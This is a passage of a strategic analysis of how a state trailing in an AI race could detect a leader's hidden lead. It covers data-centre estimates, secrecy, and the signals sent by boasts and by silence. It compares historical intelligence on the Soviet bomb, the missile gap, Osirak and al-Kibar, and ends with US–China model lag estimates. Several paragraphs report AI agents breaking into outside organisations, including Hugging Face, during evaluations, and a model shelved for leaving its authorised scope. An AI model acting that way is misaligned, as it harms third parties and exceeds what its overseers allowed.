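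The power estimates are rough. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts about 80% of them within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, which for Colossus 2 means between 676 and 1,324 MW. Analysts can also misidentify equipment. Epoch's cooling model once gave an unrealistic estimate of 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft data centre in Wisconsin because the analysts had mistaken one type of cooling unit for another. Images also go out of date. Epoch AI finds that the record for compute at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, so on average it grows by about a fifth within two months of an image being taken.

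Outside observers miss some sites altogether. Epoch estimates that its database covers 46% of the world's AI compute, with a 90% range from 30% to 79%. The coverage is incomplete partly because Epoch concentrates on large, recent sites, and a government with its own satellites and spies would presumably find more. But data centres below 100 MW are hard to find, and together they could hold a lot of chips.

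The same amount of power can also support very different amounts of compute, depending on the chips. In November 2026 Epoch revised its view of which chips Huawei had installed at Wuhu, another Chinese site. Its power estimate barely changed, from 199 to 197 MW, but its compute estimate fell from 97,000 H100-equivalents to 53,000 (Epoch AI, *AI data centers updates*, 2026). With Colossus 2's mix of chips, the same power would support about 230,000.

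Spending figures arrive late but can be unusually precise. Anthropic published the prospectus for its share sale on 26 October 2026. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026), it shows that the company spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of the year. A state that was behind and relied on the filing would have learned about January's spending nearly ten months later. Contracts are a better guide to future spending. Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter post *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) puts the company's commitments to buy compute at roughly $800 billion, though some of those agreements are conditional. A government programme would not have to file a prospectus at all.

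### Why a visible data centre doesn't reveal the work inside it

Working fans show that chips are running, but not whose model is on them. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* (2026) records that Anthropic agreed in May 2026 to use all the capacity of that older SpaceXAI site. The building presumably looked the same from above afterwards. A laggard that still credited the site's 276,000 H100-equivalents to SpaceXAI would have overrated that company and underrated Anthropic. Epoch lists Anthropic, SpaceXAI and the coding-tool company Cursor as users of Colossus 2, but for many sites the arrangement is secret.

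Because of this, outsiders can't always tell which company has the most compute. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI used about 1.74 million H100-equivalents and Google DeepMind about 1.58 million. But DeepMind's figure could be anywhere from 1 million to 2.5 million, mainly because Google also uses its chips for other products and rents them to other firms. Epoch published these estimates about eight months after the date they describe.

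The pictures also don't show what the chips are computing. A large site might be training one frontier model, running hundreds of experiments, answering customers' questions, or doing several of these at once. Epoch AI estimates that a laboratory with a million H100-equivalents could carry out dozens of GPT-4-scale training runs at the same time. A site may also be doing less computing than its capacity suggests, since Epoch puts average power use at 60–80% of capacity.

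A leader can therefore speed up its research without building anything. If it moves from splitting its compute evenly between research and customers to giving research 80%, its researchers get 60% more compute. Anthropic made a similar, smaller shift. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates that training, research and internal use made up at least $1.20 billion of the company's $2.33 billion compute bill in the first half of 2025, and at least $5.93 billion of $8.95 billion a year later. An analyst who knew the later total but assumed the earlier split would have guessed about $4.6 billion, and the article's estimate is nearly 30% higher.

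Customers might notice such a shift if the service became slower or the company rationed it. But another shortage isn't much of a signal when shortages are normal, and Anthropic says it has "consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment", where customers want more than it can supply.

Algorithmic gains are even harder to detect from outside. METR was confident that Anthropic's acceleration did not come from faster growth in training compute, so a foreign analyst who tracked only the company's chips would have had no reason to suspect the acceleration.

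These uncertainties multiply. Suppose the laggard knows a site's power to within a factor of 1.4 either way, believes that between half and two-thirds of the site is used for research, and doesn't know whether the leader's methods are ordinary or three times as efficient. Its highest estimate of the leader's effective research effort will be nearly eight times its lowest (1.96 × 1.33 × 3). Better satellite pictures would reduce only the uncertainty about power.

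A state that is behind can also overestimate how much a leading programme is doing. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) reports that, according to its prospectus, Anthropic had delayed training a powerful new model because of security concerns. An outside analyst who had seen the company's chips arrive could reasonably have assumed that training was under way.

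### People, papers and released models

A company may reveal a change of direction when it starts hiring specialists in a new field. This hiring can come long before any results, and it doesn't indicate whether the work will succeed. If hundreds of researchers disappeared from public life, as in Hendrycks's example, outsiders might infer that a secret project existed without learning how far it had got.

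Staff who change jobs reveal more. The essay *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* suggests that most AI laboratories have similar abilities largely because researchers often move between them and take secrets along. It adds that this could change if governments began to treat AI secrets as a matter of national security. A gap that had stayed small for years could then widen at the same time as outsiders lost one of their better ways of noticing it.

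Papers can disclose methods, which satellite images can't show. But the developer chooses what to publish and when, and it may wait until it has something better. A paper is therefore good evidence of what the developer could do some time ago.

A released model is the strongest public evidence of what the leader can do, since outsiders can test it as soon as they have access. But it shows only a minimum, because the leader may have a better unreleased model and may also have blocked some of the released model's abilities. For example, OpenAI says the public version of GPT-6 Astra refuses advanced cyber requests.

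### The hidden lead in 2026

Outsiders can usually date a model's release but not the day its developer first had it working, so public records give only a minimum for the hidden lead. METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026, Anthropic announced the model in April, and METR added its measurement to its public chart on 8 May. On 7 August, according to Reuters, OpenAI said it could not rule out "critical" cyber abilities in GPT-6 Astra. It began releasing the model to selected customers 27 days later, on 3 September. The true intervals were longer, since OpenAI was already using Astra internally by 7 August, when it paused some of that work.

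At the usual pace, a month of progress adds only about 1.2 points on Epoch's index, which is less than the uncertainty in a single model's score. A six-month lead would be about 13 points if progress inside the laboratory were 1.9 times that pace.

OpenAI's mathematics model shows that a company can publish a system's results while keeping the system private. In September 2026 OpenAI claimed a result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. On 6 October it published 722 manuscripts from the same model, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026). OpenAI warned that results without a formal computer check could contain errors. Rivals could study hundreds of examples of the model's mathematics, but they could not test it on anything else, such as finding flaws in software.

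Companies keep some models internal indefinitely. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in September that OpenAI had shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because in internal tests the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. The lead then stays hidden until the company releases an equally good model. A release does not always end the hidden lead, as with Anthropic's Models 3 and 4.

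In the first section's example, the laggard could attack in time if the leader hid its system for two months, but not if the leader hid it for four. The 2026 cases show intervals of at least about a month, which doesn't settle whether a typical hidden lead would leave the laggard time to attack.

Accidents sometimes expose what companies meant to keep internal. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during what should have been an isolated cyber evaluation. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out. METR investigated and reported on 26 August that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents had taken part. Foreign governments learned from the incident how a large group of agents could behave against a real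 network, which ordinary test scores don't measure, but the detailed account came six weeks after the attack.

Anthropic's disclosure took longer. According to Anadolu Agency, the company announced on 30 July that Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an unnamed internal model had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April. The announcement came about three months or more after the earliest test. Other governments may not soon find out whose a hidden system was or what it could do, even when it acts on the outside world.

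### What secrecy costs

A leader that wants to hide its progress can keep quiet about its research, delay releases, understate its results, or mix sensitive work with commercial work in the same data centres. Some of this happens for other reasons, such as safety testing. Hiding progress for long is expensive, at least for a company.

The most obvious cost of hiding a model is lost revenue. Anthropic took in $11.6 billion between April and June 2026, or about $3.9 billion a month, and made its first quarterly operating profit, of close to $1 billion. Suppose, for illustration, that its newest model brought in a quarter of those sales and that customers would not have bought an older one instead. Hiding the model for four months would then have cost about $3.9 billion, roughly four times that profit. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic will also have to pay an average of $103 billion a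 year for its five largest compute deals by stated value once suppliers deliver, more than twice its annual revenue at the second quarter's pace.

A company that stopped selling its best models would struggle to pay those bills without another source of money. A government could provide the money, and might think a military lead worth a few billion dollars, but it would then have to hide a very large budget as well as the models.

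Secrecy also makes it harder to recruit and keep researchers. Those who can't publish have less to show for their work, and some will prefer a rival that lets them talk about it. Hendrycks similarly warns that the American companies would lose much of their workforce under very strict security.

Leaks become more likely as more people know a secret. If 200 people know about a breakthrough, and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of revealing it in any month, the chance of at least one leak within six months is about 70%. Restricting the secret to 50 people cuts that to about 26%, but also keeps the other 150 from helping. Both figures assume that people leak independently and that every leak reaches the laggard, so they overstate the laggard's chance of finding out.

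Theft is a further risk. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games in which players acted as governments and AI companies racing each other. Stealing algorithmic secrets or a trained model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, was among the most common events. The paper relies on the recollections of three people who ran the games, and players risk nothing by ordering a theft, so it is better evidence that informed people would attempt theft than that spies would succeed.

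### Exaggerating progress

A programme can also look more advanced than it is. A company may exaggerate its progress to impress investors or recruits, and a government may do so to discourage a rival. *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* describes a choice facing a state whose AI has helped it build weapons that could destroy another country's nuclear forces. The state can hide the weapons so that its rival has no reason to prepare countermeasures, or display them in the hope that the rival gives in without a fight. The chance of winning without a fight also gives a state a motive to claim weapons it doesn't have.

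Outsiders can check some claims. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* uses public disclosures, technical papers and supply-chain data to examine whether the Chinese company Meituan could have trained a one-trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips. Such analysis can show that a claim is impossible, but a claim it finds plausible may still be false.

OpenAI's mathematical results are harder to fake. Many of the manuscripts come with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, so a sceptic can verify them without access to the model. But a valid proof doesn't show how much computing or human help went into finding it.

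A company's statements to investors are more believable than its interviews, because false claims in a prospectus can bring lawsuits, but the company still chooses what to emphasise. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic plays down the danger of AI in its filing to sound as normal as possible. He also reads the filing as describing a business plan built on recursive self-improvement, which Anthropic claims it needs to avoid losing to its rivals. A foreign government that regarded such self-improvement as a red line could learn from the filing that Anthropic intended to pursue it, but not how close the company was to achieving it.

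Suppose a leader announces a breakthrough 80% of the time when it has one and 40% of the time when it does not. For a laggard that starts with an estimate of 10%, the announcement raises the probability of a real breakthrough to

(0.8 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.9) = 0.08 / 0.44 ≈ 18%.

That is just below the 20% at which the laggard in the first section would attack. The leader doesn't know the laggard's threshold or its starting estimate, so a boast meant to discourage a rival could instead provoke an attack.

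### What silence reveals

If releases and papers are evidence, so is their absence, as the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov recognised in 1942 when American and British papers on nuclear fission disappeared from the journals. Take a leader that goes quiet 90% of the time after a breakthrough and 30% of the time otherwise. With the same 10% starting estimate, silence raises the probability of a breakthrough to

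(0.9 × 0.1) / (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.9) = 0.09 / 0.36 = 25%.

This silence raises the laggard's estimate above its 20% threshold, even though it has seen nothing alarming and three-quarters of such silences would have an innocent explanation. If the leader keeps publishing, the estimate drops to about 1.6%.

A leader that understands this could keep publishing minor work after a breakthrough. If it publishes as much as usual, the laggard learns nothing from how much it publishes, and the estimate stays at 10%. A leader that has always been secretive gets the same protection without extra effort. One that has published freely for years can't suddenly stop without attracting attention, so it would have to become secretive well before it had anything to hide, and accept the disadvantages of secrecy for longer.

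A laggard also needs time to notice that a leader has gone quiet. If a company normally releases a model every three months, the laggard has to wait about that long before it can tell that a release is missing, which adds to the detection lag.

The 30% figure for ordinary silence is hard to estimate, and events in 2026 suggest it can change quickly. Anthropic delayed training a model over security concerns, and OpenAI paused training and shelved a release for safety reasons. A rival could have mistaken any of these for the quiet that follows a breakthrough. If the laggard allowed for such pauses and put the chance of ordinary silence at 60%, it would raise its estimate only to about 14% after the same silence and would not attack.

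## How well states have read secret weapons programmes

In early 1942, while training as an air force engineer, Flerov noticed that recent American, British and German physics journals no longer mentioned fission, and he inferred that the research had become secret. He had already helped to discover that uranium can split without any outside trigger. *Stalin, Fuchs and the Soviet Bombs*, a letter in Physics Today, recounts that he wrote to Stalin that April to ask for a Soviet nuclear project and complained that officials had ignored his earlier letters. It is unclear whether Stalin ever saw Flerov's appeal, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Georgy Flerov*.

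Flerov was right that physicists abroad were working in secret, but the absence of published papers hid programmes of very different sizes. The American programme was about to become enormous, while the German one employed perhaps 1,000 people in all, according to an estimate the historian David Holloway cites in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018). Anyone relying only on the journals would have had reason to fear both countries equally.

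### Spies inside the Manhattan Project

The Soviet government already had much better evidence than Flerov's. In October 1941 a Soviet agent in London passed on the MAUD report. In it, a committee of British physicists concluded that a bomb was feasible with about 25 pounds of highly enriched uranium and might take two or three years. Holloway says the Soviet leadership did nothing with the report. German troops were advancing on Moscow, and Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the secret police, suspected a trap because his British agents' information seemed too good.

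Stalin ordered a small atomic research project in September 1942. A review of Holloway's history in the New York Review of Books attributes the decision more to the MAUD report and news of German work than to Flerov's letter. The project had little support, and in September 1944 its scientific director, Igor Kurchatov, pleaded with Beria for more in a letter that the Wilson Center has published. By early 1945 the Soviet project was probably no bigger than the German one.

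Meanwhile, Soviet spying had become very good. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, described the plutonium bomb in detail. Soviet agents also reported that the Americans would test a bomb on 10 July 1945, with an expected force of 5 kilotons. The test took place on 16 July, and the explosion was several times as powerful. The spies had learned what the Americans could build and roughly when, but apparently not how they planned to use it. Holloway has seen no document showing that Moscow knew of the plan to use the bomb on Japan.

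Stalin made the bomb the state's highest priority on 20 August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima and 46 months after the MAUD report had reached Moscow. In the first section's example, the laggard had 12 months to detect a breakthrough, decide and attack. A government as slow as Stalin's would have missed that deadline by almost three years. Most of the delay came from disbelief and from a war that left few resources for anything else, and very little came from American secrecy.

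### Why Moscow copied the bomb

After Hiroshima, nobody could doubt that the United States had the atomic bomb. Under the earlier rule, a state that is behind attacks when a × h × p × L > c, where p is the probability that the leader is ahead. Hiroshima had raised p to 1, but Stalin still didn't attack, because a, h and L were low.

The chance that a Soviet attack would work was close to zero. The Soviet Union and the United States were allies until the summer of 1945, and afterwards the Soviet Union had no bombers that could have destroyed the American plants in Tennessee, Washington State and New Mexico. Sabotage might have been possible, but it would have exposed the agents who were supplying the bomb's design.

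Stalin also thought an American attack unlikely in the near future, which kept h low. Holloway says Stalin saw that the Americans were demobilising and tired of war. He expected the next major war in 20 or 30 years, once Germany and Japan had recovered, which left the Soviet Union time to catch up.

Stalin's view of the bomb's importance is harder to establish. *Soviet nuclear espionage in the USA during World War II* says that he and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, thought it would matter relatively little in a full-scale war. In 1946 he told a journalist that atomic bombs were for frightening people with weak nerves. But he was also committing a ruined country's resources to a programme that involved more than 600,000 people by 1951, so he can't have thought the bomb unimportant. He may have meant that a few bombs could not defeat the Red Army, which was probably true in the first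 years of the American monopoly.

For the Soviet Union, copying the American bomb was a better response to being behind than war. Kurchatov and Yulii Khariton, who ran the Soviet weapons laboratory, chose to follow the American plutonium design because they were under pressure to work quickly. Soviet spying had revealed the gap, and it also helped to close it. A state that learned only that it was behind, and not how to catch up, would have had a stronger reason to consider force.

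While his scientists worked on a bomb, Stalin tried to deny the Americans any diplomatic advantage from their lead. Holloway says in American Experience's *Soviet Reactions to Hiroshima* that Stalin became harder to deal with because he expected any concession to invite further demands. The Wilson Center suggests instead that the display of American power may have intimidated him. He could have been both tougher in negotiations and more careful about war, as he was during the Berlin blockade, when he raised the tension but stopped short of fighting.

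### The Soviet test of 1949

The United States was ahead in the race for the bomb and wanted to know when the Soviet Union would catch up, but the CIA's analysts got the date badly wrong (Steury 2005, *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*). In October 1946 they expected a Soviet bomb between 1950 and 1953. By July 1948 they thought mid-1953 was the most probable date and mid-1950 the earliest. They repeated this estimate on 24 August 1949, five days before the Soviet Union tested its first bomb.

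The analysts' main error was to underestimate the Soviet uranium supply. They relied on pre-war geological surveys, which suggested that the Soviet Union had little usable ore. Soviet prospectors found more at home, and according to Holloway most of the early project's uranium came from Eastern Europe, much of it from new mines in the Soviet zone of Germany.

American intelligence had a strong clue that the surveys were misleading. In January 1947 a source at a chemical plant in Bitterfeld, near Leipzig, reported that the plant was sending the Soviet Union 30 tons of very pure calcium a month. The United States made only 3 to 5 tons a year. Calcium that pure had no plausible use in such quantities except extracting uranium metal. The shipments implied that Soviet plants could be producing up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month. The analysts saw this implication but rejected it because they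 believed the Soviet Union did not have enough ore.

Later evidence met similar resistance. A 1949 status report in the National Security Archive mentions a newly completed plant that looked designed to extract plutonium. The report left open the possibility that the evidence had been misread, or that the Soviets might have built the plant before they had anything to process, as the Americans had done during the war.

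The American project was a better yardstick for the Soviet one than Steury thinks. In June 1947 the analysts assumed the Soviets had at most a small experimental reactor, like the one the Americans first ran in December 1942. The Americans tested a bomb about 31 months after that, and adding 31 months to June 1947 gives January 1950, the analysts' worst-case date. The first Soviet reactor had actually started on 25 December 1946, and the Soviet test came 32 months later. The worst-case date was only about five months too late, because the analysts had dated the reactor about five months too late. Their most probable date was almost four years off.

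One correct report may have made the 1948 estimate of the Soviet bomb project less accurate. According to that estimate, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*, the highest Soviet authority had been seriously disturbed by the lack of progress in the summer of 1947. The project was late, since Kurchatov had first promised a bomb in 1947, but it could be well behind its own schedule and still be years ahead of a rival's forecast.

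The Americans noticed the explosion itself quickly. A network for detecting atomic tests had been running routinely since the spring (National Security Archive). It would not yet have been running if Kurchatov had met his original deadline. On 9 September, 11 days after the test, the director of central intelligence gave President Truman a report of abnormal radioactivity over the northern Pacific (Burr 2019).

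Truman did not attack the Soviet Union, and in January 1950 he ordered work on a hydrogen bomb. The timing of the first Soviet thermonuclear test, in August 1953, also shocked the Americans, according to the Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project*. If Washington had planned a preventive attack around its best estimate of when the Soviets would have their first bomb, it would have thought it had several more years to carry it out.

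### The German bomb

American and British scientists made the opposite mistake about Germany and overestimated its bomb programme. German chemists had discovered fission, and refugee physicists knew how able their former colleagues were. But in 1942, when the armaments minister Albert Speer asked Werner Heisenberg what he would need to build a bomb, Heisenberg named such a small sum that Speer concluded the physicists weren't serious. The forum essay *Are you really in a race?* dates Germany's decision not to attempt a bomb to June 1942. German leaders thought the work would take too long to affect the war, and they needed the men and materials elsewhere.

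Germany gave up trying to build an atomic bomb in June 1942, but the Allies did not know. In February 1943, Allied saboteurs wrecked the Norwegian plant that supplied Germany with heavy water, a material for reactors, to hinder a bomb programme that no longer existed. The Allies learned how little the Germans had achieved only in late 1944, when American investigators captured German scientists' papers in Strasbourg. By then the Manhattan Project was too far advanced for the discovery to stop it.

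Roosevelt approved the American programme in October 1941, before Germany had decided whether to build a bomb. Fear of a German bomb was reasonable then, so the essay seems too harsh in calling the race a mistake from the start. The fear later became outdated without anyone in Washington noticing. German officials had worried about the Americans on even weaker evidence. Heisenberg later said that reports of American military funding had increased Berlin's interest in nuclear physics, but Literary Hub's *Inside the International Race to Invent the Atomic Bomb* points out that there was no such funding for a bomb before the war.

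A state could also go on believing a false alarm for decades after its cause had gone. The forum essay attributes the huge Soviet biological weapons programme of the 1970s partly to a belief that the Americans would cheat on the 1972 treaty banning such weapons. President Nixon had in fact ended the American programme.

### How satellites closed the missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and two months later it launched Sputnik. American officials began to fear a "missile gap", in which the Soviets would soon have enough missiles to destroy the American bomber force on the ground. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, encouraged this fear. In February 1959 he announced that his factories were mass-producing ICBMs, and that June a CIA paper accepted the claim as fact, according to *Closing the Missile Gap* (Parkinson and Potter, 1975),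 the agency's own history of the affair.

The table gives successive American forecasts of how many ICBM launchers the Soviet Union would have in mid-1963. The true number was 91. The August 1960 forecast in the middle column is the one the CIA's director preferred.

| Date of estimate | Main forecast | Air Force forecast |
|---|---|---|
| February 1960 | 350–450 | 640 |
| August 1960 | 400 | 700 |
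| June 1961 | 150–300 | 550 |
| September 1961 | 75–125 | about 250 |

American analysts understood the first Soviet ICBM fairly well, but they missed a decision about how many to build. Because the Soviets kept testing the missile, the analysts assumed that they would deploy it in large numbers. The missile was cumbersome and its fuel could not stay in the tanks for long, so in about 1958 Soviet leaders apparently decided to build only a few and wait for a better model.

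Some evidence suggested that the forecasts of Soviet missile numbers were too high. A panel of outside experts had expected 20 to 30 further test flights by July 1959, but by late August the Soviets had made only 15. In early 1960 analysts examined about 95 suspected launch locations and could confirm only the test range. Roland Inlow, who led the CIA's missile analysts, calculated that a force of 500 missiles would require up to 500,000 construction workers, and nobody had found any sign of them. The Air Force replied that American intelligence was missing the evidence.

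Neither side could prove its case without better coverage, but the American U-2 spy flights ended after the Soviets shot down one of the planes on 1 May 1960. Three months later the agencies' preferred forecasts for mid-1963 ranged from 200 launchers (Army and Navy) to 700 (Air Force), and the estimate carried 36 dissenting footnotes. Parkinson and Potter observe that the dissents served the short-term interests of the individual services. *Reflections on the Soviet Strategic Missile Threat of 1960* (1981) recalls that John Kennedy campaigned for president on the missile gap while the press reported that the Soviets had hundreds of launchers.

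Satellites then replaced the planes. A mission in August 1960 brought back the first usable pictures, and images from June and July 1961 showed two ICBM complexes. Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the West, had reported that the missile gap was a hoax. His report would not have been conclusive on its own, but it was consistent with the photographs and with evidence from the test range that a new missile was replacing the old one.

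The Office of the Historian's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961) contains the next estimate, from September, which put current Soviet strength at 10 to 25 launchers. That was still too high, since later analysis found only 4 in mid-1961. The analysts now had good coverage of more than half of the most likely deployment areas, where they had found five confirmed or possible complexes. This coverage helped, because a rough calculation from it comes close to the number of launchers the Soviets had two years later. Five complexes in half the area suggest about ten in all, which at eight launchers each makes 80, and the Soviets had 91.

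The Air Force still believed the Soviet Union had about 50 launchers. According to the Office of the Historian's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8/1–61* (1961), one of its reasons was that the Soviet Union's aggressive foreign policy indicated a substantial missile force. Khrushchev was bluffing about the size of that force, and his boldness had helped convince some American officers.

The United States had about 40 operational ICBMs in 1961, ten times as many as the Soviet Union, which it had feared was ahead. It responded to the imagined gap with a build-up. The forum essay suggests that this brought large missile forces forward by about five years, which is plausible but hard to test, since the Americans would have built some missiles anyway. The false alarm did not lead to war, though the belief that the Soviet Union had hundreds of missiles, which made it seem more threatening,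 would also have made a preventive attack look extremely dangerous.

### Osirak and what followed in Iraq

Israel could plan its 1981 raid on Iraq's Osirak reactor without uncovering a secret, because France was building the reactor openly and international inspectors had access to it. Israeli leaders predicted that Iraq would use it to make plutonium for a bomb. They attacked on 7 June because the reactor would soon begin operating. The Israeli government said this would happen in July or September, after which bombing the reactor could have spread radioactive material over Baghdad. An Israeli election was due on 30 June, and critics suspected that this also influenced the timing.

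Israel also lost no aircraft in the raid, and Iraq, which was already fighting Iran, was in a poor position to retaliate. But Iraq then turned to secret ways of enriching uranium. Some of its engineers worked with calutrons, large electromagnetic machines that the Manhattan Project had used and that Western specialists considered obsolete. Export controls aimed at modern centrifuges did little to expose the calutrons.

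American intelligence suspected that Iraq wanted a nuclear bomb but missed most of its weapons programme. When the Gulf War began in January 1991, the coalition's target list included two nuclear sites. Inspectors found more than 20 after the war. The massive air campaign failed to destroy the programme largely because the coalition did not know where most of it was.

Analysts had underestimated Iraq once and were reluctant to do so again. In October 2002 American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. They relied partly on purchases of aluminium tubes, which most of the agencies thought were for centrifuges, and on a defector's invented account of mobile biological laboratories. The State Department's analysts dissented on the nuclear question. The Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country after the American-led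 invasion of March 2003, concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991 and found no significant stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons.

Saddam Hussein contributed to the error by staying ambiguous about his weapons, partly because he did not want Iran to think him weak. Better evidence was available before the war, because inspectors had returned in November 2002 and reported by early March that they had found no sign of a revived nuclear programme. The American government invaded anyway. It was so confident of its estimate that it took the lack of evidence as a sign of successful concealment, much as the Air Force had done with missiles.

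### What set the date of the attack on Syria

Satellites had photographed a large building at al-Kibar, in the Syrian desert, but American analysts could not tell what it was for. In the spring of 2007 Israel shared pictures taken inside it, which showed a nearly finished nuclear reactor resembling one in North Korea.

The American and Israeli governments had the same evidence but responded differently. American intelligence was confident that the building held a reactor but had low confidence that Syria had a weapons programme, because nobody had found a plant for extracting plutonium. President Bush declined to bomb it and proposed diplomacy. Israel, which was much closer and had more to lose, destroyed it on 6 September. Israel then stayed silent so that Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, could hold back from retaliating without being humiliated.

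Israel carried out both of its raids before the reactor could start, so the approaching start seems to have fixed the approximate date. Israel found the attacks acceptable because it expected to lose little by them. Certainty mattered in a more limited way. The photographs from al-Kibar prompted Israel's deliberations, and it would not have raided the site that September without them. But at both Osirak and al-Kibar, Israel had only strong evidence of a building and a date after which attacking would become harder, not proof of a finished plan for a bomb.

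### Why the record is a poor sample

Historians can study these programmes because somebody eventually exposed them. Projects that failed quietly or are still secret are missing from the record, which makes intelligence services look better at finding programmes than they are. But dramatic intelligence failures attract more attention than accurate estimates. Suppose analysts judged 100 programmes and were right about 80, and historians wrote about all 20 failures but only one in ten successes. Readers who saw those 20 failures and 8 successes would think the analysts were wrong 71% of the time instead of 20%. Nobody knows how far the two distortions cancel out, so a state that is behind can't get a usable error rate from these cases.

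The attackers were also in a different position from a state behind in an AI race. Israel was militarily stronger than Iraq and Syria, and the United States was vastly stronger than Iraq. None of their targets could retaliate with nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union in 1945 is the closest of these cases to a state facing a more advanced rival, and it didn't attack, though it lacked the means. No state is known to have bombed the weapons programme of a stronger nuclear power, as a state behind in an AI race might consider doing.

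Most of these programmes also depended on mines, reactors or launch pads, which are easier to find than software. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) agree with Hendrycks that a superintelligence project would probably be too large to hide. But the Manhattan Project took 0.4% of American national income in its peak year, and some people who might have noticed it did not. When Heisenberg and his colleagues, then prisoners in England, heard about Hiroshima on the radio, he at first refused to believe that the weapon was an atomic bomb. Physical facilities, once found, can also show how urgent a threat is. The Americans settled the question of the missile gap by counting launchers, each of which was part of the threat, and Israel could time its raids by the date a reactor was due to start. A lagging state that has found the leader's data centres may have no comparable number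 or date to work from.

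## How the United States and China judge the gap between them

The closest AI equivalent to a count of missile launchers is the number of months between the release of an American model and the release of a Chinese model that does about as well on the same tests. Epoch AI finds that American companies have built every record-setting model on its Capabilities Index since 2023, and that Chinese models have trailed by four to 14 months, with an average of seven.

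The American government also measures the gap, through the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). President Trump's AI Action Plan directs the centre to test China's frontier models and assess international competition in AI, as CAISI noted when it first evaluated DeepSeek in 2025. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in the spring, and in July it published *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), on the best model from a Beijing company. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) also tested both models, but only on cyberattacks, for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026).

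Several of these estimates compare open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed ones. This is a reasonable substitute for comparing the two countries because the best Chinese models are mostly open and the best American ones are closed. Alibaba keeps some of its strongest models private, but one of them, Qwen 3.6 Max, scored slightly below Kimi K2.6, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, in data that Epoch AI (2026) published in May. The table adds a later estimate from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

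| Estimate | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Open and closed models, general ability | 4 months |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, five fields | about 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, overall | about 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, cyber only | about 4 months |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, cyber only | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3, cyber only | 6–7 months |

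UK AISI's range is narrower than the 6 to 10 months it measured for open models released between January and September 2025. The range also understates how far behind DeepSeek is. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, DeepSeek's V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was released seven months earlier and was not among the best models at cyberattacks even then.

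### Why the estimates disagree

DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro level with American models released only two months before it. CAISI estimated that the same model was eight months behind, mostly because it used different tests. On GPQA Diamond, a public set of graduate-level science questions, V4 Pro scored 90% and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 91%. On PortBench, a private test in which models rewrite programs in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44% and Opus 4.6 scored 60%. A developer can choose which results to publish, and its models' training data may include public questions. CAISI committed to a list of tests before it saw the scores.

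The forum essay *How far behind are open models* estimates that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Its comparison of public and private tests may exaggerate the gap, because evaluators often run open models on other companies' servers, which can lower the models' scores. CAISI avoided this problem by running the Chinese models on its own servers.

CAISI combines its tests by estimating an ability for each model and a difficulty for each task, using the same kind of curve that linked index scores to test results earlier. Each additional 200 points on its ability scale triples a model's odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5, the best American model in the comparison, scored 1,260 and V4 Pro scored 800. If V4 Pro solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93% of the time. The eight-month gap is therefore large in practice, at least on tasks of that difficulty.

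The gap also varies between fields. Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, and El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026), a Spanish version of a Bloomberg Businessweek article, says that it practically matched Anthropic's most advanced model at a fraction of the cost. In one of the magazine's tests, which was to build a website for an imaginary coffee shop, most of the seven models produced a fully working site. Kimi K3 did so for $11.91 and Anthropic's Fable 5 for $48.99. Because most of the models passed, the test can compare their prices but can't show which of them could handle harder tasks.

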